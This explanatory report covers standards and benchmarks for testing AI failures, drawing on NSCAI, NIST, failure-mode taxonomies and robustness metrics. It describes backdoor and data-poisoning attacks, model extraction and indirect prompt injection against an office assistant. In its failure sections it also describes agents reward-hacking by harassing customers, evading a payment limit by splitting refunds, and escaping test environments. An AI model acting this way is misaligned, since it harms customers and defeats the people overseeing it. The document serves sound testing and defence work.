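# Standards for testing how AI systems fail, and the case for shared benchmark datasets

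## What a testing standard for AI failures is, and who asked for one

A testing standard for AI failures is an agreed, published method for finding out how an AI system fails. It would specify which failures testers look for, how they provoke them, what data they use and how they report the results, so that two laboratories testing the same system could compare their findings. Some failures result from attacks, while others happen without an attack because the system learned the wrong thing or met conditions its makers never tested. In 2020 and 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had set up, asked for testing that covers both. Pieces of such a standard now exist, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the US government's measurement agency, still listed testing methods and metrics among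 the areas that urgently need standards.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong, described specifically enough to test for. For a program that marks vehicles in aerial photographs, "misses vehicles under snow" is a failure mode, while "is inaccurate" is too vague. A test for that failure runs the program on snowy photographs and compares its marks with marks that people have made. The photographs and the human marks together form a dataset. Once somebody freezes the dataset and adds a scoring rule, such as the share of vehicles found, it becomes a benchmark, and developers can rank their programs on it. Engineers call the whole process of checking a system TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose. A program can pass verification but fail validation,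 for instance if the specification never mentioned snow.

*Data-Centric Governance* (2023) bases its approach to governing AI on the observation that a requirement such as fairness stays abstract until somebody turns it into a dataset and an evaluation to run against it. The observation is correct, but the approach has a drawback, because whoever picks the test photographs decides what a requirement such as "works in snow" means.

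A company that writes its own test suite chooses the cases, can change them at any time, and may publish a score without them. A technical standard is a document in which interested parties set out common terms, methods or requirements, so that they make these decisions together. In the United States, industry leads standards work and government experts contribute. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. A regulation is binding in itself, because a public authority issues it and can punish those who break it.

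NIST published a plan for AI standards in August 2019, before the Commission made its request. An executive order that February had required the plan. In it, NIST (2019) listed tools that must accompany standards, including datasets in standard formats for training and testing, metrics, testing methods, benchmarks, testbeds and auditing tools. Its recommendations included a federal standards coordinator, more government staff in standards bodies, more research, and more work with companies and other countries. NIST also warned that a standard introduced too early can hold a technology back, and that one introduced too late may not fit what industry has already built.

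### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A tester can read them, see where the program's behaviour changes (at an age limit of 18, say, or when a disk is full), and try a few inputs on either side of each boundary. Testers don't need to try every input, because they can see from the code which inputs the program treats alike.

Training sets the behavior of a machine-learning system by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, so there are no written rules whose boundaries a tester could check. Testers also cannot try every input, because even a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. They have to test a sample, and the value of the test depends on how well that sample matches the conditions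 of use.

Even a pass is hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Testbed for Government* (2023) says that designers often cannot explain why a system failed or, when it succeeds, make sure that it did so for the right reasons. A system built to find vehicles, for example, may be detecting roads instead, so it would do well on motorways and miss a lorry in a field. Jane Pinelis, who worked on testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* that AI brings new failure modes, depends on its training data, and comes without guarantees of performance.

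Correct output is also harder to define for the vehicle finder than for a payroll program, which has one right answer for each employee. People disagree about a blurred shape at the edge of a picture, and somebody must decide how sure the program has to be before it marks anything. A low threshold finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. More test data will not settle where to set the threshold or which fairness metric to use. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of practices for government agencies, treats both choices as value judgements that agencies should document.

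### What the Commission asked for

Congress created the Commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The Commission published recommendations through 2020 and a final report in March 2021. Its requests on testing are spread across these documents and addressed to recipients with very different powers.

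NSCAI wrote *Key Considerations*, published in July 2020, for the heads of agencies critical to national security, such as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It divided failures by cause, drawing on recent work that included a 2019 list of failure modes. Intentional failures come from an adversary who attacks the system, its data or its supply chain. Unintentional failures happen without an adversary, as when a system that did well in one environment cannot adapt to another. NSCAI told agencies to conduct "red teaming for both intentional and unintentional failure modalities". Red-teaming is a structured search, by people or programs, for inputs and situations that make a system fail.

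The Commission's advice is firmer about attacks than about other failures. To prepare for attacks, it recommended adversarial testing tools and dedicated teams that try to break systems. For failures without an attacker, it asked for tests on "a thorough list of realistic conditions", which assumes that such a list can be written. In March 2021, in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, chapter 7 of the NSCAI final report, the Commission conceded that the limits of an AI system's competence are difficult to anticipate. In *Key Considerations*, it also asked for consistent metrics and test reports across agencies, but said in the same section that significant work remained before anyone could say what the right metrics were. The expanded version, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, April 2021),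 calls the practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling".

More exact wording on data and environments is in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, also of July 2020, but its testing proposals were for the Department of Defense alone. The Commission wanted the department to draw up a common AI testing framework within six months of receiving the task. The framework was to include:

- requirements written so that somebody can test them, and that describe realistic operation;
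- methods and metrics for properties such as robustness and resistance to attack;
- rules for testing a system again when its use or surroundings change;
- "data quality standards to appropriately select the composition of training and testing sets".

The Commission separately recommended tools for building test beds, both in simulation and in mixtures of simulated and live conditions, because these allow more realistic testing earlier in development. It called for repeated testing because data in the field drifts away from laboratory data over time. It also said that with one set of practices for all systems of a type, such as object detection in overhead imagery, the department could compare competing products and find a substitute if an attacker compromised one of them.

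NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) uses the phrase "exemplar data sets" to refer to research data. To speed up research, the Commission proposed that Congress give the Department of Energy $25 million a year for five years to curate complex public datasets in fields such as biology, engineering and the social sciences, with NIST helping to develop standards for documentation and formats. A reference set of failure cases, on which different testers can check their methods against one another, is a different kind of dataset, but it could use much the same arrangements: a public host, regular updates and common documentation.

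In chapter 7 of *The Final Report*, NSCAI asked NIST to provide "standards, performance metrics, and tools for qualified confidence" in AI models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. This went beyond the test beds of the July memo because a training environment is the simulated or physical setting in which a system practises. NSCAI also asked NIST to update the standards, metrics and tools regularly, working with experts and users from industry, universities and government. The wording is brief because the main chapters contain only headline recommendations. The Commission explained in the report's introduction that the concrete steps for agencies are in separate "Blueprints for Action".

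NIST was an obvious choice for the Commission, but perhaps an awkward one. Its standards work relies on voluntary participation, whereas the Secretary of Defense can order a military laboratory to use a testing framework. Choi (2025) argues in *NIST's Software UnStandards* that people's faith in the agency for software and AI safety is misplaced. By Choi's account, NIST tried to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s, failed, and reversed course, which is why its recent risk frameworks disavow concrete metrics and outcomes. If so, the Commission gave the job to an agency that had already retreated from a similar one. The situation has changed a little. NIST has outlined a draft standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), opened a voluntary programme that tests models on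 blind data.

### Justified confidence

The Commission says testing should deliver "justified confidence", a phrase it took from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, a 2019 international standard on assurance for systems and software of every kind. That standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". According to the standard, people need such grounds before they depend on a system, and the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds must be.

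The word "justified" means that confidence must rest on evidence, since NSCAI noted that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. It also rules out a single pass mark, because the evidence needed depends on what the system does. A program that helps an officer decide where to fire needs far more evidence than one that sorts archive photographs. The Commission put the question to whoever is in charge: in the given circumstances, "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

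Suppose a tester draws $n$ photographs at random from the conditions of use and the vehicle finder fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$. No failures in 1,000 photographs therefore supports the claim, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the vehicle finder fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of 3 in a million, the tester needs a million photographs with no failures.

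This calculation assumes that the test photographs are a random sample of the conditions in which the program will be used. If the tester collected them in June, the result gives no grounds for confidence in how the program will perform in January. The calculation doesn't apply at all to an attacker, who searches for a photograph on which the program fails. So a single test score, however good, cannot cover both kinds of failure.

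The Commission cared about adoption as well as safety. It warned that if AI systems routinely disappointed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. Its July 2020 memo presented the testing framework as a way to get AI into the field faster. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study of AI testing for the military, quotes the Commission's call for an entirely new type of testing and discusses justified confidence as one of the things that win users over. But an agency eager to field a system has a reason to conclude that its confidence in the system is justified, which is a good argument for having someone else set the test.

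### The parts of a standard

A standard would have to begin with a list of failures, since testers cannot compare results if they describe the same failure differently. It would then need robustness tests, which measure how well a system's performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, by chance or by attack. These tests cover only the changes their designers thought of, so a standard also needs rules for red-team exercises and a way to turn the findings into test items that others can rerun.

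The items then need to be collected in shared exemplar datasets, so that different testers can check their results on the same cases. Wrong labels or an unbalanced choice of cases would make the comparison unreliable, so the datasets need measurable quality criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness for a stated use. For a system that acts in the world, testers must also know how closely, and in which respects, a training or test environment has to match the conditions of use. Finally, companies, governments and independent testers need a process for agreeing on all of this and revising it as the systems change.

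## Which failures a standard has to cover

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is the list behind NSCAI's division between intentional and unintentional failures. It covers both attacks and accidents. More than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years, and engineers and lawyers could not keep up. When developers and lawyers were shown a failure from the list, they often interpreted it as something familiar, such as stolen files, a mistake that leads testers to look for the wrong thing.

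The list has eleven intentional failures, or attacks, and six unintentional ones. For each attack, it gives the security property at stake. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access the data and the model, integrity means only they can change the system, and availability means they can use it when they need it. The list also shows whether the attacker breaks any access rule. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker breaks none and sends queries as a customer would, so a security test that looks for break-ins would miss them.

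### The eleven attacks

Three of the attacks alter the system's input. In one, noise added to an X-ray changes the reading from "normal" to "abnormal". In another, specially designed sunglasses defeat face recognition. In the third, an attacker makes an image classifier do a different job, such as counting squares. All three harm integrity, and the last also harms availability. A test for these attacks needs pairs of original and altered inputs, people to confirm that the right answer has not changed, and a limit on how much the attacker may alter, because otherwise the attacker could always succeed by swapping in another patient's X-ray.

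Four attacks tamper with what goes into the system: its training data, a model downloaded from a public collection, training done by an outside company, or the ordinary software the system depends on. All four harm integrity, and some also harm confidentiality or availability. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers added malicious records to data used to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. At a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, the dose changed by 75 per cent for half the patients.

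A model can score well on ordinary test data and still have a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a secret trigger, because it behaves well on every input without the trigger. Testers need to know where the data and models came from, and they need models with deliberately planted backdoors to check that their detection method works. The records needed to verify a model's origin can be missing. In one public model collection, researchers found a model whose digital fingerprint did not match the published one, and 22 models with no fingerprint.

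The remaining four attacks harm confidentiality by extracting information. An attacker may reconstruct private training data, work out whether a person's record was in the training set, or copy the model. In the fourth attack, a malicious supplier recovers a customer's training data. Researchers copied a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. To test for leaks of training data, someone must hold the list of training records and count how often the attacker guesses right within a fixed number of queries, compared with chance. To test for model copying, the tester compares the copy's answers with the original's.

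### The six accidents, and reward hacking

Four of the six unintentional failures concern conditions that training or testing left out. In one example, a program learned in simulation to reach a goal without touching lava, but could no longer avoid the lava when researchers moved it slightly. The list also includes common corruptions, such as fog or a tilted camera, and "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered inputs that researchers find by searching for cases a system gets wrong. Testing for these failures requires labelled cases from both the old and the new conditions, so that testers can measure the drop in performance.

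The fourth entry, incomplete testing, is a mistake by the testers rather than a behaviour of the system, so it belongs in a standard's rules on procedure. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is more likely than an attacker altering the sign. Their definition of an unintentional failure, a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", is also too narrow for their own list, because it excludes incorrect outputs such as a classifier misreading a sign in fog.

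The definition does fit reward hacking, in which a system raises the score it was given without doing what its designers wanted. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a number for each, and adjusts itself to collect more. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe the aim of such training as the highest total reward that the system can expect, with later rewards discounted. Written out, the total is

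$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Each depends on the situation and the system's action, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward $r$ is only what the designers managed to write down, which can differ from the reward they meant, $r^*$. Reward hacking happens when the total for $r$ goes up while the total for $r^*$ stalls or falls.

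*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives an everyday example. A company tells an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that aggressive, guilt-inducing messages work, and it escalates until it is harassing people, but the cancellation figures look excellent.

A test therefore needs a second measurement that the agent is not trying to improve. This is hard to get, since designers who could compute $r^*$ would have used it in the first place. They can usually run a slower check on a sample, such as having people read a few hundred of the agent's messages.

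Side effects differ from reward hacking in that the system completes its intended task. For example, a robot told to move a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. The evidence for a side effect is a record of everything that changed in the room, compared with the changes the task required.

### One attack in two schemes

NIST's own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers only attacks. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It also leaves conventional hacking to conventional cybersecurity, so it omits the 2019 list's attack on underlying software. It sorts the remaining attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

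An attacker's goal is to make a system unavailable, make it misperform, or extract private information. With generative systems, which produce text or images, a fourth goal is to get round the owner's restrictions and misuse the system. Access means what the attacker controls, such as some of the training data, the model itself, or only the queries. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where they know almost nothing.

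One example from the 2019 list is a backdoored street-sign classifier. It labels stop signs correctly unless they have a particular sticker on them, in which case it labels them as speed limit signs.

| | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Backdoor machine learning | Backdoor poisoning, code NISTAML.023 |
| Property harmed | Confidentiality and integrity | Integrity |
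| Access | Attacker does some or all of the training, and breaks access rules | Control of training data and test inputs, or of the source code |
| Knowledge | No label for this example | White-box, if the attacker trained the model |
| Stage | No separate field | Training, then use |

The NIST entry is closer to a test plan. The tester takes over part of the training data, adds the sticker to some pictures, trains the model, and then shows it signs with and without the sticker. NIST's definition of integrity is better too. The 2019 wording says only that authorised parties alone can modify the system, which doesn't cover an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray without touching the system. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation by its result, a system that misperforms in the way the attacker wants.

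The 2019 list is also too old to include indirect prompt injection, which NIST codes as NISTAML.015. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will later read. Qi and colleagues describe a real weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The closest entry in the 2019 list covers attackers who alter their own queries, but in indirect prompt injection the query comes from the victim.

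### Where the division breaks down

The line between intentional and unintentional failures is clear enough in these examples, but three kinds of case blur it.

Poisoned data can look just like data with accidental errors. If clerks had mistyped those warfarin records, a tester looking at any one of them would see the same wrong number. Vassilev and colleagues say that detecting poisoned data in a large training set may be very difficult. The cause still matters for the test, because accidental errors are scattered, while an attacker places errors where they do the most damage. Suppose an attacker plants 100 records among a million and an auditor checks 1,000 at random. The chance that the auditor sees none of the planted records is $(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent. If clerks had instead got one record in fifty wrong, the same audit would give a good estimate of their error rate.

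People can also turn a chance failure into an attack. A customer-service agent might grant a refund it shouldn't in one conversation out of 10,000, and the company may decide to accept that. Then a customer works out which wording caused it and posts it online, and the next day 500 people try it on the same agent. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that supports this worry. If a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. A low failure rate among ordinary customers therefore doesn't mean the rate will be low among people who are trying to cause the failure.

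The hardest case to classify is a failure that is neither an attack nor clearly an accident. Suppose a company forbids refunds above $100 without a manager's approval, and its agent pays a customer $300 in three instalments. No attacker was involved, but "accident" is a poor word for it if the agent had been given the rule and found a way around it, as some agents did in 2026 when they got out of their test environments. The split refund could count as reward hacking if splitting the payment improved some score, but the payment log won't show whether it did.

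### How newer lists handle agents

Recent taxonomies deal with intent in different ways. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* records who caused a risk (a human, an AI system or something else) separately from whether it was intentional, meaning that it was the expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The split refund falls under "AI, intentional", but whoever classifies it has to guess what the agent expected. The scheme is part of a database of 1,725 risks. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compiled the database from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks, and found the same word used for different problems and different words used for the same problem.

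*Who Owns This Agent?* distinguishes harm that a well-meaning operator causes unintentionally from harm that a malicious operator uses the agent to cause. This distinction is a sensible basis for deciding who should answer for the damage, but it is less useful to a tester, because the split refund and an honest misreading of the refund rules both count as unintentional.

Other lists leave motive out. *AgentDoG* (2026) separates the source of a risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. Under the categories in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the split refund is an "unconfirmed or over-privileged action" that caused financial harm. *AgentDoG2* (2026) has 21 failure modes, all tied to what an agent observably does or outputs. One is a plan that omits a safety constraint the agent could see when it decided. To show that this happened, a tester needs only the text the agent received, including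 the $100 limit, and the record of payments. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sorts failures of open agent systems along six dimensions, which include the phase of the system's life and the trust boundary the failure crossed, but not intent.

Microsoft's lists remain closer to security. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents that year's taxonomy as a continuation of the 2019 work. The 2025 taxonomy covered failures unique to agents, such as impersonation, and older ones that agents make worse, such as poisoned memory. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories after a year of attacking deployed agents. A standard with a fixed list would have been out of date within about a year.

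Observable behaviour is the better basis for a standard, because two laboratories can agree on what an agent did even if they disagree about why. The old division, based on whether someone was trying to make the system fail, is still worth keeping as a description of the test, because the tester always knows whether someone was.

Leaving out motive has a drawback, because the right fix can depend on it. An agent that misread the $100 limit needs clearer instructions, while one that evaded it may find another way around whatever the company does next. But a tester can investigate which happened by stating the limit more plainly, blocking split payments, and seeing whether the agent stops or tries gift cards.

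### Known and unknown risks

A list of failures needs broad coverage, but existing tests concentrate on one type of risk. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by whether testers are aware of the risk and whether anybody understands it.

- Known knowns, which testers monitor and understand, account for 170 benchmarks. An example is a fixed set of prompts known to draw out abusive text.
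- Known unknowns account for 33. Testers expect the risk but don't know what form it will take, so these benchmarks search, for instance for new ways round a model's restrictions.
- Unknown knowns account for 5. Researchers in another field have documented the problem, but safety testers overlook it.
- Unknown unknowns account for 2. Here the method turned up behaviour that nobody had predicted, such as harmful patterns that appeared only when several agents interacted.

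Distribution shift, the failure in the lava example, is among the unknown knowns, although the 2019 list already named it. This classification is a little unfair to the field, because Yu and colleagues searched for benchmarks with terms such as "safety", "bias" and "adversarial", but not "robustness", and so probably missed some tests of changed conditions. Still, the low count supports their complaint that such work seldom reaches safety testing. The last category can never contain any benchmarks, because a risk stops being unknown once somebody has a benchmark for it.

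Which failures a standard has to cover also depends on how much each one matters. Safety engineers treat risk as severity times likelihood, but 166 of the 210 benchmarks mainly report a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

The review shows that similar refusal rates can hide a large difference in how often failures occur. In one benchmark, a 2024 model refused about 83 per cent of requests for sexual content and 85 per cent of requests for violent or extremist content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content made up 5.9 per cent of the total, and requests for violent or extremist content made up 0.8 per cent. Multiplying each failure rate by how often such requests occur gives roughly 10 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1 per 1,000 for violent or extremist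 content.

To include severity, Yu and colleagues use

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = B \times C \times S$$

where $B$ is the failure rate on the benchmark, $C$ combines how often the situation arises with how often a failure leads to real harm, and $S$ is the cost each time. Their example is a chatbot with 1,000 daily users that someone might trick into reproducing copyrighted text. They take a failure rate of about 1 in 100, assume that 1 query in 100 is an attempted trick and that 1 infringement in 1,000 leads to a court case, and use a typical award of about $32,000. With some 3 million queries a year, the expected cost is around $10,000.

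They offer this as a rough illustration, and the result is sensitive to the choice of $S$. The awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions, and the expected loss should be based on the average award, which the few huge ones pull up. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread reported in the review, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the estimated loss rises above $100,000. The formula also works better for accidents than for attacks, because the share of queries that use a trick can jump overnight once the trick is public, as with the 500 refund seekers.

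### A coverage table for one agent

The table below uses the example of a shop's customer-service agent that can read accounts and send payments. "Partial" means that methods or benchmarks exist but testers have not agreed on the data and scoring. No cell has an accepted test, meaning one that independent laboratories already use and whose results they interpret in the same way. The cells in bold lack even an agreed starting point.

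| What goes wrong | How severe | Test with no attacker | Test with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds an order that the rules exclude | Small sum, often recoverable | Partial: simulated customers, known correct refunds | Partial: instructions hidden in emails or web pages |
| Agent shows a customer someone else's bank details | Serious and irreversible | Partial: invented accounts, checks on every reply | Partial: the same accounts, with testers trying to get them out |
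| Agent repeats a bad pattern from its training data | Can run for months unnoticed | Partial: comparison with decisions that people have audited | **No accepted test** for a trigger the tester doesn't know |
| Agent hits its target by harming customers | Repeated and slow to surface | **No accepted test** | **No accepted test** for customers who exploit the target |
| Agent gets round its payment limit | Potentially large | **No accepted test** | Partial: testers urge it to split payments |
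| Agent and other companies' agents go wrong together | Unknown | **No accepted test** | **No accepted test** |

The cells marked "partial" offer little reassurance. For hidden instructions, Vassilev and colleagues point to AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether data from outside tools can hijack an agent. But they also say that research on defences against attacks lacks reliable benchmarks, so papers routinely report results that can't be compared.

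The ratings in the severity column are judgements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could notice before the damage was done. Its own ratings are illustrative and not validated.

Severity should influence where the testing effort goes, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and wrongly refunds $80 in one out of 5,000, the shop loses $160 a day. If it also leaks bank details in one out of a million, a leak happens about every 100 days. At $50,000 per leak, that costs an average of $500 a day. The rarer failure costs more and is much harder to test for. By the $3/n$ rule for trials without a failure, showing that leaks are rarer than one in a million takes 3 million conversations without a leak, or 300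 days of the shop's traffic.

No table like this can include a failure that nobody has thought of. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues AI risks for standards bodies to copy from, but warns readers not to treat the list as exhaustive. It is intended as a checklist, which makes an engineer less likely to overlook something. A standard could also require a minimum amount of open-ended searching for failures, and require suppliers to publish the gaps in their testing. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues come with a statement of the risks they leave out. For the shop's agent, such a statement might begin with the gap in the table's bottom row, which is that nobody has tested it alongside other companies' agents.

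## Robustness testing: measuring failure without and with an attacker

Once testers have a list of failures, they need to measure how often each one happens. Robustness tests cover both chance changes, such as fog in a photograph or a customer's odd phrasing, and changes that an attacker picks to do the most damage. The procedure is much the same for both, but the calculations differ.

### The procedure

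Suppose a tester wants to know whether the shop's customer-service agent still applies the refund rules when customers word their requests differently. The tester would measure whether the agent pays the correct refund, which two people could agree on by reading the payment log.

The tester then defines the allowed changes. A rephrasing must not change the right answer. "I'd like my money back" can replace "please refund me", but "the parcel never came" can't, because the shop's rules may treat a lost parcel differently. The test finds nothing if the changes are too mild, and if they remove information the agent needs, the tester ends up counting impossible tasks as failures.

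Next, the tester either samples from the allowed changes at random or searches them for one that breaks the agent. The score compares the result with the same agent's performance on the original requests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the ratio

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the share of tasks the agent completes under normal conditions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}$ is the share it completes after the change. They calculate it separately for rephrased instructions, for faults in the agent's tools, and for harmless changes in its surroundings, such as renamed data fields. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, has adopted all three ratios. An agent that handles 92 of 100 original requests correctly, and 84 of the rephrased ones, scores 0.91.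 The cap at 1 introduces a small bias. An agent that rephrasing doesn't affect at all will do slightly better in some tests and slightly worse in others, and because the cap discards the better results, its average comes out below 1.

The last step is to report the uncertainty, which depends on more than the two totals. The fall from 92 to 84 could mean that rephrasing broke ten requests and fixed two, or that it broke fourteen and fixed six. If rephrasing had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as fourteen to six about 12 per cent of the time. Only the first split is decent evidence of a weakness, so a test report should include the paired results.

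Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. A single failure after a rephrasing may therefore have nothing to do with the rephrasing. In a 2026 report on benchmark statistics, NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 large language models on three benchmarks to estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the scores.

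### Average and worst cases

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write average-case robustness as

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph from the conditions of use $D$, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier. The change $c$ comes from a set $C$, in which each change should appear about as often as it does in the world. The formula gives the classifier's average accuracy on changed photographs.

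For an attacker, the usual measure is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le b\big)$$

where $\delta$ is what the attacker adds to the photograph, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its size and $b$ is the limit. A photograph now counts as a success only if no allowed change makes the classifier fail.

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can be far apart. Suppose there are 100 photographs and ten allowed changes. Each change makes the classifier fail on five photographs, and no photograph fails under more than one change. The average accuracy across the ten changes is 95 per cent. An attacker who can choose a different change for each photograph can make the classifier fail on 50 of them, so the worst-case accuracy is 50 per cent.

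Hendrycks and Dietterich print the worst-case formula slightly differently, with the minimum over changes outside the probability. Taken literally, their version makes the attacker choose one change for all the photographs, and the answer in this example goes back to 95 per cent. Some attackers print a single sticker and put it on every sign, while others compute new noise for each image, so a standard has to specify which kind it is testing for.

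Testers can seldom calculate the worst case exactly, because there are too many possible changes, so they run an attack program and count how often it succeeds. If it makes the system fail on 40 of 100 photographs, the worst-case accuracy is at most 60 per cent, and a better attack could lower it. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences. A worst-case score therefore means little unless it comes with the name of the attack and the limit on it. Red teams that adapt their search to the defence usually lower the score further.

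The limit $b$ is harder to define for text than for images. Testers can measure how far two photographs differ pixel by pixel, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while changing twenty may leave it intact. In practice, testers require that the meaning of the text stay the same, which a person or another model has to judge.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known average-case benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used software to damage ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each type of damage has five levels of severity, making 75 versions. The software varies the damage where it can, for example by generating different fog for each photograph.

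For each type of damage $c$, a classifier's corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is its error rate at severity $s$. The bottom line is the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so without this division the harder types would dominate the total. The average of the 15 values, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better.

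ResNet-50, a classifier designed in 2015, had an mCE of 76.7, but most of its apparent progress in robustness over AlexNet came from classifying clean photographs better. Its error rate on those was 23.9 per cent, against AlexNet's 43.5. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score that first subtracts each classifier's error on clean photographs. For example, if damage raised AlexNet's error from 44 to 84 per cent and ResNet-50's from 24 to 64, ResNet-50's ordinary score would be 64/84, or 76. But both classifiers' error would have risen by 40 points, so its relative score would be 100. The real results were similar, with relative robustness hardly changing between the two designs. SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, did slightly better than AlexNet on clean photographs but had a worse mCE, 104.4.

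Under the benchmark's rules, researchers could train on other kinds of distortion but were not supposed to train on these 15, and had to disclose it if they did. Anyone could download or recreate the photographs and rerun the test. These are good features for a standard to copy.

The mCE's main weakness as a measure of risk is that it gives all fifteen types of corruption equal weight, whereas the formula for average-case robustness weights each change by how often it occurs in the world. Snow therefore counts as much as compression, even for a camera in Dubai. Testers who know the conditions of use can re-weight the results if the benchmark publishes a score for each type.

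### Tests for agents

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) apply a similar design in *ToolRobustBench* to agents that call software tools. They wrote 40 small tools, such as a weather lookup and a calendar, which always return the same output for the same input, and used 16 of them in the main test. Starting from 48 tasks, they altered one thing at a time, using 14 kinds of change at three severities. Running seven models with and without these changes produced 15,456 results. Fixed code scored them, so the scores don't depend on another language model's opinion.

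| What Zheng and colleagues changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Names and descriptions of the tools | 91.8% |
| Wording of the user's request | 77.3% |
| State of the run, such as timeouts or partial failures | 68.8% |
| Output that the tool returned | 45.5% |

The success rate fell from 86.9 per cent under light changes to 72.4 under medium and 49.1 under heavy ones. Three models had perfect scores on the unaltered tasks, so only the altered tasks showed differences between them, with scores ranging from about 71 to 77 per cent.

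The tool-output result needs some care because the hardest changes removed part of the output, but scoring still required the original answer. A person checked 60 of these items and found that the answer was still recoverable, at least in part, for all the light items and 70 per cent of the medium ones, but for only 7 of the 20 heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that unanswerable tasks do not explain the failures, which is fair for the light items but not for the heavy ones. If a weather tool no longer returns the temperature, an agent should report the gap, but a score that requires the temperature rewards a lucky guess instead.

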